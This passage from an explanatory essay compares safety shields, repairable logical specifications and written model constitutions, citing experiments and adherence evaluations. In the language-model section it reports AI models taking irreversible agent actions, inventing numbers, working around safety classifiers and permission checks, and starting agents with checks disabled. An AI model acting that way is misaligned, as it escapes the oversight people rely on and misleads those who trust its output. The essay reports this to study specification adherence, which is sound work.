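SafeQIL reduced the cost by 30% to 92%, but the demonstrators had no violations and earned more reward on three of the four tasks. An older method that infers explicit constraints had a lower cost than SafeQIL on the circling task, at 5, with about the same reward. It also had a lower cost on the button task but did the task much worse. The results come from three training runs per task and sometimes varied widely between runs.

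SafeQIL also puts the constraint back into the reward, where people can't read it. The agent learns to avoid what is unfamiliar, but unfamiliarity is only a proxy for danger.

### Repairing a rule when its assumptions fail

Robust shields allow for uncertain probabilities, whereas Georgescu and colleagues change the logical rules themselves when the environment breaks an assumption. They keep the rules explicit by writing them in generalised reactivity of rank 1, or GR(1), a fragment of linear temporal logic. A GR(1) specification has the form "if the environment satisfies these assumptions, the system will satisfy these guarantees". It can express safety and liveness properties, and a program can compute a controller for it in polynomial time.

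The repair works as follows.

1. A checker compares what happens at each step with the assumptions.
2. If an assumption fails, the system pauses the agent and weakens the assumptions until they are consistent with what has happened.
3. A program tests whether a controller can still satisfy all the guarantees.
4. If none can, the program produces a strategy by which the environment could defeat any controller. A learning algorithm uses this strategy to weaken the guarantees.
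5. The program computes a new shield, and the agent continues.

In the mine example, the repaired rule requires the pump to run when the water is high, unless there is methane. Georgescu and colleagues prove that a repaired specification is always achievable and never leaves the agent without a permitted action. The opposite repair, letting the pump run in methane whenever the water is high, would also resolve the conflict, so someone who knows which outcome is worse should check the change.

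They tested the method by training agents in the environment the specification described and then breaking an assumption. In the mine, an agent with an ordinary shield for both rules complied in every training episode but in none after the change. Constrained policy optimisation and a Lagrangian method complied in about 1% of episodes after the change. The agent with the repairable shield always complied. A fixed controller computed from the repaired rules also always complied, but it earned much less reward than that agent (−1,018 compared with −765).

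In Seaquest, the researchers made the submarine's oxygen run out twice as fast below a certain level. The repair kept the rule that the submarine must never run out of oxygen but relaxed some of the requirements that it reach divers at particular depths. The agent again always complied, whereas one with an ordinary shield never did. Agents using the two constrained methods also complied, but they were so cautious that they earned about 20 points, compared with 59 for the agent with the repairable shield.

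Compliance here means satisfying the repaired guarantees, which may be weaker than the original ones. A repair provably never makes the guarantees stricter, so it can't prohibit a harm the designer forgot or close a loophole in her wording. The method also can't detect a blocked methane sensor if the false label is consistent with the assumptions. The method requires a finite set of discrete labels, and repairs can be slow for large specifications.

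### Written rules for language models

Developers of language models publish long documents on how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* calls the Model Spec a "formal framework", but the Spec is written in ordinary language, not logic. Anthropic calls its document a constitution. These are explicit specifications, but they usually influence the model's behaviour through training. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, training after the initial learning from text aims to align the model's behaviour with the values in the constitution.

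This training typically includes ranking answers and rewarding the better ones. *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that written specifications often contain contradictions and gaps, so the people and algorithms that rank the answers have to decide what the rules require. The model then learns from these decisions, which are a proxy for the text.

Even careful readers can disagree about what a specification means. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested five OpenAI models on scenarios that bring principles into conflict. Frequent violations of OpenAI's specification were 5 to 13 times as common in scenarios where the models' answers differed most, and some of these cases revealed direct conflicts between its principles. Three leading models acting as judges agreed only moderately on which answers complied.

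Models have nevertheless become better at following these documents. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports OpenAI's results on 596 prompts covering 225 clauses of its specification. In one prompt, a developer has told the model to reply only with a single haiku and a user asks for three, so the model should write one. Another model graded each answer, using the specification and a short note on what compliance meant for that prompt. The compliance rate was 72% for GPT-4o, 80% for o3, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute figures too seriously, because the prompts are not weighted by importance. The prompts also represent simple everyday situations, not attempts to trick the model, and the specification has changed since OpenAI trained the older models.

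*How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* describes a harder test, in which an auditing program pressures models over several turns of conversation. The paper splits Anthropic's document into 205 testable statements and OpenAI's into 197. The violation rate fell from 15.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0% for Sonnet 4.6, and from 11.7% for GPT-4o to 3.6% for GPT-5.2. These drops could be due to training on the documents, general improvements or the models' ability to recognise a test. The remaining violations included irreversible actions by agents and made-up numbers.

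Anthropic also reports progress in its own assessments of later models. It found that Claude Sonnet 5 followed the constitution better than Sonnet 4.6, and it reports particularly high adherence for Claude Opus 5. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints, though slightly worse than Opus 5 on misaligned behaviour overall. In fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored internally, Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, or started other agents with permission checks disabled.

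### Readable rules and false confidence

The best defence of explicit specifications is that people can read, test and correct them separately from the reward function. In Dargasz's design, a human judge can tell the robot that it should have rescued the drowning person. The robot then adds a rule that it has a duty to rescue a person in the water, and its other rules stay the same. In a single reward function, a bonus for rescues would be weighed against every other reward. The designer still has to settle conflicts between rules, for instance if the robot can reach a drowning person only by pushing someone else off the bridge.

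Formal rules can also reveal mistakes before the rules are used. When Georgescu and colleagues added a requirement that high water must always eventually clear, their software reported that no controller could guarantee this, because methane might stay in the mine forever. A reward function for clearing the water would not have revealed this problem. To fix it, they had to assume that the methane repeatedly clears for at least two steps.

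The objection is that people can trust a precise rule more than they should. The mine's ordinary shield had a perfect record in training and failed completely once the environment changed. Testing a rule on its own isn't always enough. In the experiment by Wachi and colleagues, the safety check's error rate alone was not enough to predict whether stronger selection would make the system safer or more dangerous, because that depended on the reward model.

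False confidence is a greater danger with language models, because the document people read does not directly control what the model does. Correcting a shield's rule and recomputing the shield changes what the agent can do, whereas a model may need new training after a sentence in its constitution is corrected, and may still not learn the intended change. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* finds significant gaps in the public evidence on both how models behave and the processes developers follow.

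Designers can reduce the danger by testing the rule together with the agent that will operate under it, including in situations that break the rule's assumptions. They also need evidence that does not depend on the rule's labels. For example, the delivery company could compare its robots' collision logs with damage claims from the public to find collisions that the bump sensors missed.
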